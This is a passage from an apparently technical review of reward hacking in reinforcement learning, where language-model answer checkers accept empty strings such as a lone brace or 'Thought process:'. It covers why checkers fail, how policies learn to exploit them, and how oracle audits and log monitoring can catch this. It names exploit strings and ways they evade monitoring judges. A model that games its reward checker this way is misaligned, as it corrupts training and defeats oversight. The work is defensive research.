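The first step matters because a probe can fail before it reaches the weak part of the checker. In one of Ray's tests, a program that validates structured data accepted none of 80 faulty inputs. This looked like a perfect score, but the records showed that the program had failed to read any of them. Similarly, an extraction program may discard an unboxed "Thought process:", but a policy could still learn to box it.

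The fourth step guards against a checker that is strict only because it recognizes few formats. When Ray replaced the Hugging Face rules with a narrower program, the ten wrong acceptances disappeared, but the number of readable outputs fell from 90 to 76 out of 100. The narrower program still accepted all 40 correct answers in that test, but it might have rejected some if the answers had been more varied.

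### What zero acceptances can prove

Suppose a checker rejects a probe on all 471 questions. If its true acceptance rate is r and the questions are a random sample, the chance of seeing no acceptances is (1 − r)^471. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/471, so with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 0.64%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the same kind of bound for any reasonably large test with no acceptances. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no acceptances.

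The bound applies to whatever the developer sampled. Huang and colleagues generated a new random string for each gibberish probe, so a score of zero bounds the acceptance rate for random strings in general. They drew lone symbols from a short list. If that list has six symbols, each was tried only about 78 times, and zero acceptances would still be consistent with a rate of almost 4% for any one of them. The difference between scores of 0.2% and 0.4% in this catalogue is even less informative, because it comes from a single additional acceptance.

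Whether a true rate of 0.64% is harmless depends on how the acceptances are distributed. If the checker accepts a brace at random 0.64% of the time on every question, the policy can gain by writing a brace only on questions it almost never solves. If the checker instead always accepts the brace on 0.64% of questions and never on the rest, a training set of 30,000 questions contains about 190 on which the brace always earns full reward. The policy could learn to write braces on those questions, particularly if they have something in common, such as a reference answer that is a set. Repeating a probe several times on the same questions, with the sampling settings used in training, would show which case applies.

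## Why checkers accept empty answers, and what this shows about reward models

A checker's prompt tells it to compare two answers, but an empty answer leaves it nothing to compare. Researchers don't yet know why so many checkers accept empty answers anyway. The evidence, a few transcripts and many acceptance rates, suggests four possible causes, each of which fits only some checkers. The checker may fill in the missing answer, or it may solve the question itself and compare the reference with its own solution. The empty answer may steer the checker's reasoning, or the checker's training examples may not have included such answers.

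### Filling in the missing answer

In the brace transcript, the verifier treated "{" as {0.3}, although 0.3 appeared only in the reference answer. A checker that regularly completed fragments from the reference answer would accept many of them, because the completed versions would match the reference.

Language models that grade proofs make a related mistake. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark for multi-step logical reasoning, gives an example in which a proof derives "Controlled" from "Operational" and "Dispensers" without citing the rule that connects the three terms. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language models accepted it, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves. *LogicGraph* calls this a gap-filling bias. This bias is weak evidence about empty answers, because a proof that lacks one rule still contains most of what a grader needs, unlike a lone brace.

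*Which Loopholes Get Found?* reports a retest that is more relevant to the brace. Some checkers received a prompt with the reference and the policy's answer but not the question. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from 2026, accepted "{" for 84.7% of 471 mathematical problems and "Thought process:" for only 3.2%. Without the questions, it couldn't have solved the problems. A brace can be the first character of a mathematical object such as {0.3}, while "Thought process:" can't, so a habit of completing answers would produce this kind of difference. But the study doesn't include the model's written output, so there could be another explanation, such as the model treating the brace as a formatting error.

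The retest also shows that the weakness still existed in 2026, although it can differ sharply between related models. With the same prompt, Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, never accepted the brace.

Two results count against the idea that checkers generally accept empty answers because they fill in what is missing. In the gibberish transcript, the verifier returned 1 without filling anything in. Removing the question from the prompt also made a very large difference for some checkers. It should make little difference if a checker takes the missing answer from the reference, which is still in the prompt.

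### Solving the question instead of comparing answers

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4, when told to compare the policy's answer with the reference, sometimes solved the question itself and compared its own solution with the reference instead. The checker then returns YES whenever its own solution matches the reference, whatever the policy wrote.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large models tend to solve the question themselves, even when their output doesn't show it. They use this idea to explain the uneven effect of size in the Qwen2.5 family. In their account, the 0.5-billion-parameter model detects only surface differences, so it rejects almost any answer that looks different from the reference. The models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters detect rough similarities in meaning and accept too much. Those with 7 and 14 billion compare answers more precisely, and those with 32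 and 72 billion solve the question. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis and tested only the part about solving.

The prompt for that test omitted the question but kept the other instructions. The table gives the average acceptance rate over the ten master keys.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
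| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

On the three mathematical sets, the larger model went from accepting most of the empty answers to accepting almost none. The smaller model accepted a smaller share of them on every set.

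The exception is NaturalReasoning, where Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the empty answers when it wasn't given the question. Most of its acceptances on that set must therefore have another cause. The reference answers in this set are often long, and a long reference can reveal what the question was. That may be the cause, but the references in Multi-subject RLVR are often long too, and acceptance there fell to 4.9%.

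The experiment may also have a simpler explanation. Without the question, the prompt may contain little besides its instructions, the word "Solution" and the number 18, which makes the mismatch between the word and the number easier to detect. The results show that the question contributes to the error, but not that the checker solves the question.

The difficulty of the questions provides another test. If a checker relies on its own solution, it should accept empty answers about as often as it can solve the questions, regardless of which string the policy writes. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues had four judges reason step by step before giving a verdict, collected five verdicts on each answer, and used the majority. The next table compares the results with those for one-word verdicts. (For the two Llama 3 models, the AIME averages with reasoning are calculations from the published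 rates for each key.)

| Judge | GSM8K, one-word verdict | GSM8K, reasoning first | AIME, one-word verdict | AIME, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 95.5% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 87.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 96.7% | 89.1% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% | 77.9% | 82.0% | 7.9% |

The results with reasoning fit the solving explanation fairly well. On GSM8K, Llama 3 70B accepted each of the ten keys for between 96.1% and 97.0% of the questions, so the choice of string made almost no difference. All four judges accepted far fewer empty answers on AIME, where the problems are much harder. Llama 3 70B's 57.4% acceptance rate on AIME is still probably higher than the share of those problems it could solve.

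Qwen2.5-7B accepted empty answers more often on the kinds of questions it was better at solving. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the base version correctly answered 88.2% of GSM8K questions, 64.6% of a sample from MATH and 0.3% of the 2024 AIME problems. When the instruction-tuned version reasoned before judging, it accepted empty answers for 87.6% of GSM8K questions, 51.6% of MATH problems and 4.2% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. The comparison is rough because the model versions and question sets differ.

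The one-word verdicts are harder to explain this way. Llama 3 8B accepted 82.0% of the empty answers on AIME when it gave only a verdict, and 7.9% when it reasoned first. If it could solve four-fifths of these problems without writing anything, it should have done at least as well when it reasoned first. The acceptance rate also depends on the string, which it wouldn't if the checker ignored the policy's answer. On AIME, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" for 90.9% of the problems, a blank space for 17.9%, and the Japanese word for "solution" for 12.9%.

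Two other checkers made more errors on harder questions, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" for 37.9% of GSM8K questions, 55.2% of MATH problems and 87.0% of AIME problems, although it is prompted not to solve the question. Claude 4, whose behaviour suggested the explanation, also accepted far more of the keys on AIME than on GSM8K. It may solve only the harder questions itself, but nobody has reported that.

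A weaker version of the explanation avoids some of these problems. The checker may judge whether the reference answer suits the question, and return YES because it does. That doesn't require a worked solution, so it could happen even when the checker outputs only a one-word verdict. It would also explain the effect of removing the question, but not why "Solution" works so much better than its Japanese equivalent. This is an inference from the published rates, and nobody appears to have tested it.

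### Steering the checker's reasoning

Huang and colleagues argue that the policy's answer can influence the reasoning that a generative verifier writes before its verdict. For example, one of their probes begins "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct", and a verifier that repeats this claim in its reasoning may then accept the answer. A discriminative verifier writes no reasoning, so the answer can't influence it in this way.

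They also argue that training a discriminative verifier only to separate correct answers from incorrect ones should teach it to ignore irrelevant features of the text. A generative verifier must learn to produce a much wider range of outputs, and in doing so it may pick up accidental associations between an answer's style and its correctness.

In their results, the two discriminative verifiers accepted 0.1% and 0.4% on average over the 13 types of probe. Among the generative verifiers trained for the task, General-Verifier accepted 7.7% and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted 18.8%. In the training run with the larger discriminative verifier, xVerify-3B-Ia, the training reward and the oracle reward differed by at most 0.004 at the published steps.

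However, judges can make this error without written reasoning. The prompt that Zhao and colleagues used for general-purpose judges allowed only YES or NO, and Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B still accepted most of the master keys. Adding reasoning didn't consistently increase acceptance. Averaged over the five test sets, it raised acceptance from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered it from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B, from 80.6% to 69.4% for Llama 3 70B, and from 76.9% to 41.5% for Llama 3 8B. The judges that reasoned also used a majority vote over five verdicts, but these probably agreed most of the time because the sampling settings allowed little variation.

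The argument about training has stronger support. The next table sorts six checkers by whether developers trained them to check answers and by what they write before giving a verdict.

| Checker | Trained to check answers | Text before the verdict | Master keys accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | No | None | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | None | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | None | 12.6% |
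| Omni-Judge | Yes | The extracted answer | 14.3% |
| General-Verifier | Yes | Reasoning | 9.7% |
| Multi-sub RM | Yes | None | 1.1% |

A direct verdict gives little protection on its own, as the first two rows show. Among the three trained checkers, the one that gives only a verdict is by far the most resistant, as the argument predicts. But these three also differ in their training data, and two of them come from different base models, so the table can't isolate the effect of the output format. Neither of the two 2025 studies ran a fair test, which would train the same model twice on the same examples, once with reasoning before the verdict and once without.

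Steering also explains some strings more naturally than others. A claim of correctness or a fake system message contains words that a checker can repeat or follow in its reasoning, but a brace contains no such words. In the brace transcript, the verifier's reasoning went wrong by completing the answer, so in that case steering and filling in describe the same error.

### Missing examples in the checker's training

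A checker trained on ordinary answers learns to separate right solutions from plausible wrong ones. If its training examples include no answers that are just a brace or a random string, they don't determine how it will respond to such answers. Training could then make it either more or less likely to accept them.

That is roughly what happened when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their verifier. Acceptance rose for 11 of the 13 types of probe, including lone symbols, and fell only for gibberish and repeated phrases. The largest change was for fake system messages, from 1.7% to 32.5%. These results are consistent with the explanation, but it is difficult to disprove because it allows both increases and decreases.

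Multi-sub RM is a better test, and it suggests that ordinary training can help a great deal. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 answers that Qwen2.5-72B had labeled for correctness. Fine-tuning cut the model's average acceptance rate for the master keys from 12.6% to 1.1%, far below the 66.8% rate of Qwen2.5-72B.

The difference between these two cases may come from the answers that the developers used for training. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B learned from the answers of a strong reasoning model, which rarely produces worthless output. Multi-sub RM learned from the answers of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no training in following instructions and probably strayed from the question or stopped early more often. If so, Multi-sub RM's training data would have contained more outputs without a usable answer, labelled as wrong. Neither group reports how many there were, and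 the two checkers also differ in size, output format and number of training examples.

Adding the missing examples provides more direct evidence. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training for Multi-sub RM with 20,000 added solution openings labelled NO, the average acceptance rate fell further, from 1.1% to 0.1%. This suggests that the remaining errors came from a gap in the training examples. The result provides little evidence about general-purpose judges, which have the highest acceptance rates even though nobody fine-tuned them as checkers on a narrow set of answers.

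### A difference in prompts

Another weakness of the comparison between the fine-tuned verifier and its untuned base model is that the two probably received different prompts. When Huang and colleagues tested them on ordinary answers, the fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the question, while the untuned model's prompt omitted it and added an instruction to reject nonsense.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers kept these prompts when they tested the probes. They report pairing each probe with the original problem and the reference answer, but this may describe how they built the data rather than what each checker received. They also report including the question for all the trained verifiers. The most natural reading is that every checker kept its usual prompt, and the rest of this argument assumes this.

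If the prompts did differ, the comparison mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effects of the question and the instruction. Including the question raised acceptance for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B on all five of Zhao and colleagues' test sets. It could also have raised acceptance for the fine-tuned verifier, which would explain some or all of the increase from 23.6% to 29.5% for lone symbols. Part of the increase on the other types of probe could have the same cause.

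For gibberish, the difference in prompts makes the effect of fine-tuning look smaller than it was. The untuned model accepted 20.8% of the random strings even though its prompt told it to reject them, while the fine-tuned verifier accepted 10.6% without that instruction. If the instruction helped at all, or if including the question did any harm, fine-tuning must have reduced the acceptance of gibberish by more than the 10.2-point difference between these rates.

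The retest in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* found a much wider gap for single strings. The fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" for 63% of the problems and "Thought process:" for 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for its base model. But the retest reused the two prompts from the original study, so these figures have the same weakness. Separating the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the prompt would require running both models with both prompts, and no such test appears to exist.

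The prompts may also explain most of the disagreement between the two catalogues about Qwen2.5-72B. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, its acceptance rate for a period on MATH fell from 78.6% to 3.0%. Without the question, it also accepted none of the four symbols they tested on GSM8K and AIME. These rates are close to the 0.4% that Huang and colleagues found for lone symbols, so both studies could be right about the model, although this too is an inference.

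Leaving the question out of the prompt doesn't protect every checker. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Qwen2.5-7B received the question-free prompt with an instruction to reject nonsense, but still accepted "{" for 69% of the problems and "Thought process:" for 86%. With Zhao and colleagues' question-free prompt, the same model accepted "Thought process:" for 12.1% of MATH problems and for less than 4% of the questions in each of the other sets. Their prompt allowed only a YES or NO, while the other let the checker write up to 1,024 tokens before its verdict. The question sets also differed, so the output format may not fully explain the gap. But when the prompt included the question, this model was also much more vulnerable if it reasoned before giving its verdict.

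Including the question in the prompt isn't enough to cause the error either. xVerify-0.5B-I's prompt includes it, but in the same retest the model accepted each string for at most 0.4% of the problems.

The causes therefore seem to vary between checkers, and even between prompts for the same checker, so a change that fixes one checker may not help another. Solving the question is the most convincing explanation for judges that write out their reasoning on easy mathematical problems. It can't explain why Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a brace when it wasn't shown the question, where filling in is more plausible. None of the four explanations is very convincing for Llama 3 8B, which gave one-word verdicts and accepted most empty answers on competition problems.

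### High accuracy and vulnerability can go together

The catalogues showed that accurate checkers can accept empty answers, and developers can learn from this about reward models in general without knowing which explanation is right. Accepting empty answers barely lowers a checker's accuracy on ordinary test sets because they contain few such answers. If one answer in a set of 1,000 is empty, accepting it lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

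*Which Loopholes Get Found?* also tested whether a checker's accuracy predicts how often policies exploit it in training. The researchers first seeded exploit strings into the policy, then trained it against checkers of known accuracy. The prediction that policies would exploit less accurate checkers more often scored 0.379, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On hard questions, policies exploited R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which was 97.9% accurate, in all three runs, but exploited its base model, which was 93.3% accurate, in one of three.

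### Training seeks out the weakest point

Average acceptance rates can also mislead, because a policy needs only one string that works well. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted almost none of the 14 strings in the retest except the brace, so its average acceptance rate was about 6%. But a policy that learned to write the brace would have earned a reward on 84.7% of the problems.

"Worst case" has to mean the worst case among the strings that the policy writes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the policy learned to exploit the checker in 12 of the main runs. In only six of those did it first exploit the string that the checker accepted most often. In the other six, it first exploited a string with a lower acceptance rate because it wrote that string more often at the start.

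In six runs across the whole study, the policy learned a second string after further training, and each time the checker accepted it more often than the first. In two of these runs, Qwen2.5-7B was the checker and the policy first learned to write "{", which worked on 69% of the problems. "Thought process:" worked on 86% but was only about a quarter as common at the start. By step 300, it had replaced the brace in both runs. A developer who measured the damage shortly after the first exploit appeared would have underestimated how often the policy could eventually fool the checker.

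### No attacker is necessary

A training run can produce harmful inputs that nobody designed, because each update reinforces whatever answers the checker accepts by mistake. Security researchers usually assume that someone designs such inputs on purpose.

Keeping the checker's prompt secret, or not publishing a list of strings that fool it, may slow down a human attacker, but it does nothing against a policy that learns only from its rewards. Restricting who can send answers to the checker doesn't help either, because the policy has to send it answers in order to train.

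Without seeding, such exploits may be rare. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the original policy produced outputs from the 14 families only 19 times in 174,760 responses. The runs without seeded strings showed no exploitation within 300 steps, even with a vulnerable checker. Exploitation might have appeared in a longer run, or with a policy that writes such strings more often.

### Reward models that output a score

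Many reward models give a response a numerical score without comparing it to a reference answer. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models of this kind can score optimized gibberish above good answers, although they give random gibberish low scores.

Both explanations, filling in and solving the question, depend on a reference answer, so neither can explain these errors or why Cheng and colleagues' process reward model rewarded birthday greetings.

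Numerical scores may even make some exploits easier to find. With a yes-or-no checker, the policy has to produce a string that the checker wrongly accepts by chance before training can reinforce it. A numerical score can reward partial progress toward such a string. Similarly, an image classifier's rising confidence guided Nguyen and colleagues' search toward meaningless pictures.

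## Detecting the exploits during training

Both exploits and real improvement at the task raise the training reward. To tell them apart, a developer needs evidence that doesn't come from the checker. Huang and colleagues had a stronger model judge a sample of the policy's answers. Developers can also find evidence in the training logs, which takes less work.

### The oracle comparison

Huang and colleagues audited the policy at each checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model, in four steps:

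1. They drew 1,000 questions from the training set.
2. The policy answered them.
3. GPT-4o judged whether the answers matched the reference answers.
4. The researchers compared the resulting average, the oracle reward, with the training reward from the checker.

GPT-4o received the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer. Its instructions were to compare the two answers step by step before giving a verdict, and it didn't need to solve the question. According to the graph captions, the oracle reward comes from "combining with GPT-4o", which probably means that GPT-4o replaced the small model in the hybrid checker and the rules stayed in place. If so, the audit can't detect answers that the rules wrongly accept, but those are rare.

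With one answer per question, a gap of 0.2, like the one in the WebInstruct-Verified run, means that the checker accepted about 200 more answers than the oracle did. A gap of 0.0035, which was typical of the run with xVerify, is only 3 or 4 answers. (The averages for that run, such as 0.4315, aren't whole thousandths, so the researchers probably scored several answers to each question.)

The xVerify gap was positive at all seven published steps but didn't grow. xVerify therefore seems slightly more lenient than GPT-4o, which is harmless. A developer should look for a gap that widens, since two judges rarely agree on everything.

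False acceptances and false rejections cancel out in the gap between the checker and the oracle. If, out of 1,000 answers, a checker accepts 40 braces and rejects 38 correct answers that the oracle accepts, the gap is only 0.002. It is better to count the two kinds of disagreement separately and to read the answers that only the checker accepted. Among these, ten copies of one brace are much stronger evidence of an exploit than ten different near misses.

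A sample can still miss a rare exploit. If 0.1% of the policy's outputs are braces, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. At 1%, the sample contains about ten. A reader would notice them in the list of disputed answers but could easily overlook the resulting gap of at most 0.01.

At Huang and colleagues' batch size, the checker gives about 5.7 million verdicts in a 700-step run. Auditing 1,000 answers every 50 steps adds only 14,000 oracle verdicts. But an exploit can spread widely between audits, when the policy receives about 410,000 checker verdicts.

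### When the oracle has the same weakness

Huang and colleagues validated GPT-4o on 200 answers from each of five datasets. Two people judged every answer using the same instructions as GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and the human judges was 0.93 overall and at least 0.91 on each dataset.

GPT-4o was validated on ordinary answers, which provides little evidence about how it judges empty ones. Zhao and colleagues found a kappa of 0.90 between GPT-4o and the majority vote of five researchers on 500 ordinary answers, yet GPT-4o also accepted one of the reasoning openers they tested for more than half of the grade-school problems. They point out that Huang and colleagues used the same model as their gold standard. If the oracle also accepts the policy's exploit, the audit understates or misses the problem.

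How much this matters depends on how far the exploit has spread. Let s be the exploit's share of the policy's outputs, and let a_c and a_o be the rates at which the checker and the oracle accept it. The exploit then contributes

s(a_c − a_o)

to the gap. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, nearly all the outputs were reasoning openers, mostly "Thought Process:", and the checker accepted about 90% of them. GPT-4o accepted that phrase for at most 28.9% of the questions in any of their test sets. An audit with GPT-4o would therefore probably have shown a gap of around 0.6. When only 2% of the outputs were openers, the gap would have been around 0.01. So an oracle with a partial weakness can expose a collapse but may give little warning of one. If the oracle and the checker are the same model with the same prompt, the expected gap is zero however bad the policy becomes.

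A large gap between the checker's rewards and GPT-4o's is much better evidence of an exploit than a small gap is of its absence. The rewards diverged in Huang and colleagues' three exploited runs, so GPT-4o must have rejected many of the outputs that the checker accepted. In the runs without a gap, the audit can't rule out an exploit that fooled both judges.

### Adding more judges

Taking the oracle from another company or using a panel of judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes, and two studies from 2026 suggest that they often make the same ones.

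In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli scored the answers against the majority label from 100 people for each pair. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would have been expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

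Kohli summarizes the overlap with a formula for the effective number of independent votes,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, so a panel with this correlation could never provide more than about 2.6 votes, whatever its size.

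*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used newer judges and a different task, choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, if two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. Frontier models from different companies had about the same error correlation as models from one company.

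The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07, but the small models were wrong on about a third of all pairs. A small model would therefore still have repeated a frontier model's mistake about 43% of the time, and it would also have raised many false alarms.

Neither study tested answer checking, and people disagree about many of the sentence pairs, whereas a brace clearly does not match an answer of 0.3. Some judges differ greatly on empty answers. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" for 82.3% of the AIME problems, while GPT-4o accepted it for 1.5%. A developer can send the same empty answers to the checker and to each candidate oracle, measure the overlap in what they accept, and choose an oracle that rejects what the checker accepts.

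Some evidence of the problem also comes from training. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against reasoning judges on open-ended tasks. The policies' outputs also fooled the separate "gold" judge meant to expose reward hacking.

### Checks that depend less on a judge

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B rejected far more empty answers when their prompt left out the question. An oracle prompted this way would also reject some correct answers, such as 45° where the reference is π/4. These errors matter less in an audit than in training because the policy doesn't learn from the oracle's verdicts. But some checkers accept a lone brace even without the question, so this prompt works best as a second check.

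Rules provide a more independent check, because no sensible rule would match a lone brace to a reference answer of 0.3. In a hybrid checker, the developer can log which answers the rules accepted and which only the model accepted, with almost no extra work. The rules miss many correct answers, so the number that only the model accepted means little by itself, but a sudden increase in that number is a good reason to read those answers.

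Reading accepted answers takes little expertise, because a person can recognize an empty answer without being able to solve the problem. If 5% of the accepted answers are exploits, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. If 1% are exploits, the chance is about 40%. Reviewers can find repeated strings much sooner by sorting the answers by frequency and reading the most common first.

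Language models can do some of this reading too. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that a "judge-blind" auditing agent flagged all six hacked runs. They don't give its false alarm rate, and the rewards in that study came from rubrics, not reference answers. They also describe a detector for cheating by coding agents whose score, on a measure with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it compared ten records at once. Such comparisons should help even more with detecting empty answers, because the same string recurs across unrelated questions.

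### Signals in the training logs

A sudden rise in reward is the easiest sign of an exploit to see, but a slow exploit may never produce one. The reward also changes without any exploit: in the xVerify run, it fell from 0.555 at step 400 to 0.524 at step 450 and was back at 0.556 by step 550.

Reasoning openers made responses very short in Zhao and colleagues' run, but gibberish can make them longer. If a policy uses both, the average length may barely change, so the full distribution is worth checking. The length of the extracted answer and its distribution are worth tracking too, because a policy could write a full page of reasoning and then put only a brace in the box.

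The policy's KL divergence from its starting model also surged in the same run. Whether an exploit causes a surge depends on how the developer calculates the divergence. Suppose the starting model writes a lone brace in 0.1% of its responses and the trained policy always does. The divergence for the whole response is ln(1,000), or about 6.9, which is less than the 10 for a genuine 1,000-token solution that has drifted by just 0.01 per token. Per token, the brace's divergence is hundreds of times larger, so the per-token average detects the exploit better. Both measures also rise gradually in healthy runs.

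Nearly all the outputs in the collapsed run were the same phrase. A developer can detect this by counting repeated answers across different questions, rather than within one question, where eight correct attempts will normally agree. Some repetition across questions is also normal. If 3% of the reference answers are 2, about 3% of the policy's answers should be 2. This count can miss gibberish if every random string is different.

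Character statistics, such as the share of punctuation in an answer or how well it compresses, can reveal lone symbols and random strings, but they miss readable phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." Cheng and colleagues' policy learned to evade a formula for measuring repetition that affected its reward. A policy has no such incentive when developers only log the formula's output.

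**Held-out scores.** Benchmarks that the checker doesn't grade show whether the policy is still improving, but they are slow and noisy. In the healthy xVerify run, the score on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 18.6 at step 300 to 16.2 at step 400, then reached 21.7 by step 550. At step 400, the drop could have been mistaken for early damage from an exploit. A policy may also write braces only on questions it could never solve, which would leave its benchmark scores unchanged for a while.

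Sending a fixed set of empty answers to the checker at every checkpoint catches changes to the checker, such as an unannounced update to a commercial model. It gives no information about the policy, because a checker whose weights, prompt and settings stay the same will give the same verdicts each time, apart from random variation. To monitor the policy as well, the developer has to keep adding the policy's recent outputs to the set.

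Gupta and Joshi also advise against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's word choices are, as a sign of healthy training. Entropy can fall either because the policy is collapsing onto one phrase or because it has become more certain of correct answers.

### A worked example: a reward jump at step 450

Suppose a run uses a hybrid checker and batches of 1,024 questions with eight answers each. In this invented example, the training reward is steady at 0.55, then reaches 0.65 at step 450. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, because the standard error of a batch average is at most about 0.016, even if all eight answers to a question always receive the same verdict.

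The developer first checks whether anything else changed at that step, such as the checker's version, the extraction program or the difficulty of the questions, and finds that nothing did.

Next, the developer splits the reward by source. The share of answers accepted by the rules has fallen from 0.50 to 0.46, while the share accepted only by the model has risen from 0.05 to 0.19. If the policy had become better at mathematics, the rules would have accepted more answers. The shift could still be harmless, because the policy may have started to write correct answers in a form that the model can parse but the rules can't, such as degrees instead of radians.

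A policy can earn more reward by changing the format or language of its answers, without getting better at mathematics or writing a single empty answer. Gupta and Joshi describe one policy that learned to add a marked box so that the rules would accept its answers, and another that switched to Chinese because the checker wrongly rejected English.

The developer therefore lists the 1,556 answers that only the model accepted, starting with the most common. A lone brace accounts for 1,150 of them, spread over 700 questions. The other 406 answers are about 5% of the batch, the same level as before the jump, so the braces explain the whole increase in the model's acceptances.

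If the increase had come from gibberish, every string might have been different, and the list would have shown no repeats. A swap test covers this case. The developer takes 100 of the answers that only the model accepted, pairs each with a different question and its reference answer, and sends the pairs to the checker. A correct answer in a new format should almost always fail on another question, while a string that fools the checker on any question will keep passing. If 74 of the 100 answers are braces and the checker accepts braces 60% of the time, about 44 of them will pass. The test needs no second judge, but it can miss an exploit that the policy adapts to each question.

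| Evidence | Better mathematics | Correct answers in a new format | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the rules | Rises | Flat or falling, if the rules can't read the format | Flat or falling |
| Accepted only by the model | Little change | Rises, with varied answers | Rises, with repeated or meaningless answers |
| Swapped to other questions | Almost always rejected | Almost always rejected | Often accepted |
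| People reading a sample | Find correct answers | Find correct answers | Find no answers |
| Oracle reward | Rises with the training reward | Rises with the training reward | Lags behind or falls |

Two of these changes can happen in the same run, so the developer should also read some of the 406 answers that aren't braces. The developer can then search the saved outputs to find when the checker first accepted a brace. If that was step 212, every later checkpoint may already favour braces slightly, even though the reward looked normal for more than 200 steps.

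### Recording a found exploit

A record of an exploit should include enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. It should give the exact string, including any spaces, or, for gibberish, several examples and a description of the pattern. It should also give the checker's version, the full prompt, the extraction program and the sampling settings. Finally, it should report the acceptance rate, the number and source of the questions, and the training step at which the string first appeared.

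Gupta and Joshi's proposed reporting protocol includes many of the same details about the checker. Researchers following it would also measure the checker's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and report an oracle reward beside the training reward.

Zhao and colleagues give the same version label, "2025-01-01-preview", for GPT-4o and o1, so the label seems to identify the interface they used to reach the models rather than the models themselves. Someone who repeats the test later under that label might therefore reach a different version of GPT-4o.

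The best-documented exploit, the brace in the DeepscaleR run, still has gaps in its record:

| Item | What researchers have published |
|---|---|
| String | A single opening brace |
| Checker | R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, behind the HuggingFace rules |
| Prompt | The full text, including the question and reference answer |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 in tests on ordinary answers |
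| Acceptance rate | 63% of 471 problems, in the later retest in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* |
| First step seen | Not reported; the rewards diverged at about step 450 |
| Share of outputs | Not reported |

Without the last two items, nobody can tell whether the brace spread gradually over hundreds of steps or appeared shortly before the surge. Developers would need to know this to decide how often to audit a run.

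## Making checkers reject empty answers, and what that costs

A repaired checker has to reject empty answers such as a brace or "Thought process:", including ones it wasn't built to catch, while still accepting correct answers. A checker that answers NO to everything meets the first requirement but is useless for training.

Wrong rejections do less harm than wrong acceptances, but they still lower a policy's score. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that averaged 51.82 when trained with a rule-based checker and 54.46 when researchers repaired the checker's wrong rejections. They also report that in Rad and colleagues' experiments with random errors, the policy scored 20.8 with an accurate checker, 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections, and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. Both faulty checkers had a Youden's index of 0.3. The difference in harm should be larger when a policy can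 learn to trigger the wrong acceptances.

Little evidence from training supports most remedies. Of the 58 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, only seven tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances while training a policy.

| Remedy | Training runs | Fixed lists of strings |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the checker on solution openings | None | Rejects nearly all master keys |
| Retraining on strings found by automated search | Ten with the retrained judge on one dataset, no collapse | Some newly found strings still work |
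| A trained checker that gives a direct verdict | One, not exploited | Rejects nearly all probes |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Seven, three exploited | Mixed results |
| A majority vote of five | None | Mixed results, tested only with reasoning |
| Leaving out the question | Probably one, not exploited | Large improvement, with exceptions |
| Rules before the model (hybrid) | Eight, three exploited | No effect on strings that the rules reject |
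| Filters for length, characters or format | None with an answer checker | Depends on the filter |

### Retraining on solution openings

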